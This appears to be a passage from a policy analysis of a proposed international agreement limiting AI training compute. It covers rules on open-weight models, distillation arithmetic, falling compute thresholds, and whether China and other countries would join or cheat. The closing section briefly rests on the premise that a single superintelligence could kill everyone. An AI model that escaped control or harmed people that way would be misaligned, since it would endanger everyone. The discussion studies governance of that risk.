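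Some rewards would cost much less. Britain plans to let other countries use its AI Security Institute's expertise to test models, according to Al Bayan. Global Times reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for more help with AI skills and access, particularly for developing countries. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for such help and for computing time. The fund would probably have little influence on South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, which can afford both themselves.

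### Rules on published weights

An agreement could require developers to test models before publishing their weights and to keep the most dangerous models closed. Such a rule would cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models if China enforced it.

An agreement would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded their training limit by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of these. The MIRI draft limits further training to only 10²³ FLOP because it is meant to keep people from improving these models much, not from using them.

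That limit still leaves plenty of room. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter in use and each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so the limit would allow:

10²³ / (6 × 37 billion) = about 450 billion tokens

Training a model of this size on the roughly 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which the draft requires approval. Anyone who could get enough answers from a stronger model could therefore transfer some of its abilities to a published model without breaking the training limits. Members would also have to prevent large-scale distillation of their strongest models, perhaps by requiring defences like those Anthropic strengthened in October 2026.

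A publication rule also depends on every capable developer following it, because a single frontier model published by a developer or posted online by a thief could supply the whole world.

### Limits that have to keep falling

While the computer thresholds of the 1990s had to rise, an AI limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the largest group of chips that members could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one in three years:

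16 / 3³ = about 0.6

Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. A single invention could also make a fixed schedule outdated. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

Lowering a limit is politically harder than raising one. Computer makers welcomed higher thresholds because they could sell more, but every cut in an AI limit would forbid something companies had been doing legally. Whether a limit could be lowered would depend largely on who could block the change. The need for consensus kept the United States from changing the missile regime's rules on drones. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus,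 and the result binds countries that voted against it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, either the United States or China could block the change. This emergency power would help with a sudden discovery, but it wouldn't resolve a lasting disagreement between the two countries.

### Would China accept a slowdown?

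China has a reason to refuse a deal that freezes AI development while the United States is ahead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called at the Shenzhen meeting for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks. That falls far short of agreeing to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

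*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting China's access to technology, to get an agreement that limits both countries. Scher and colleagues rely more on shared fear and expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

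The nuclear record partly supports using threats, which helped end South Korea's attempt to buy a reprocessing plant. But South Korea, unlike China, depended on American protection. The United States has also used part of its leverage on chip controls, and each new threat gives Chinese companies another reason to stop depending on American technology. If China defied the threat, Washington would have to choose between backing down and imposing more unilateral controls.

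A threat would be more useful if the United States also promised to relax its controls once China signed, because China would then have something to gain. But the United States might worry that China would take the chips and then leave the agreement.

An equal limit would deal with part of China's objection. The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is below what leading developers in both countries already use, so neither country could keep a lead in new training by having more chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this gives up America's technological lead. Many in Washington would find that unacceptable. Bessent insists on staying ahead, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Each country could therefore reject an agreement for fear of losing out to the other.

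### Would other countries join?

Governments elsewhere could complain that the two countries with the strongest AI were deciding what everyone else may build. The complaint would be partly fair, because in the MIRI draft the United States and China are at first the only members of the council that runs the agreement. If India joined, an Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors.

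Scher and colleagues reply that the council could admit more countries later and that a small council can act faster. The draft also holds its leaders to the same training limits as everyone else, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being. Equal limits might still not be enough for a country that values its independence as much as India did when it stayed out of the nuclear treaty.

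Burnham's compact might attract more support because more countries would help to write it. Someone familiar with the plans told Politico that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers, according to the Greek news site Enikos. But Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval, and an agreement that had to satisfy the whole G20 would probably set weaker limits than one between two governments.

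Smaller countries that see open-weight models as a route to independence would have another reason to be wary of an agreement, because it would cut off the better versions they can now expect every few months. A government could keep the copy it already had and adapt it to its own language and laws, which would take far fewer than 450 billion tokens. That might be enough for a government that mainly wanted AI for schools and offices, especially if members offered cheap computing power in return, but one that saw stronger AI as its best chance of catching up with richer countries would lose much more.

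### Would a limit reward cheats?

Critics of any limit argue that it would hold back the countries that obeyed it and let the others take the lead. The Straits Times reported a related argument from Bessent, who said that keeping American developers in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Members of an agreement would be in much less danger of being overtaken if China signed, because the remaining countries are further behind. Members would also keep their own chips and engineers, so they could resume development if they saw an outside country getting close.

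Secret work by a member could be harder to deal with than development by outsiders. Scher and colleagues count both among the main threats to the agreement. Leaders who suspected a hidden project might have to choose between tolerating the risk and racing to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues considered proposing the destruction of all AI chips, which could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more because a cheating member would have to rebuild the industry. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

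Scher and colleagues also set a much higher standard than the nuclear treaty has met. People generally credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though a few countries built bombs outside it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so even one failure would be too many. If they are right, a country would have no reason to cheat, because its own people would die too. But a government that didn't believe them could see a great advantage in being the only one to keep developing AI.
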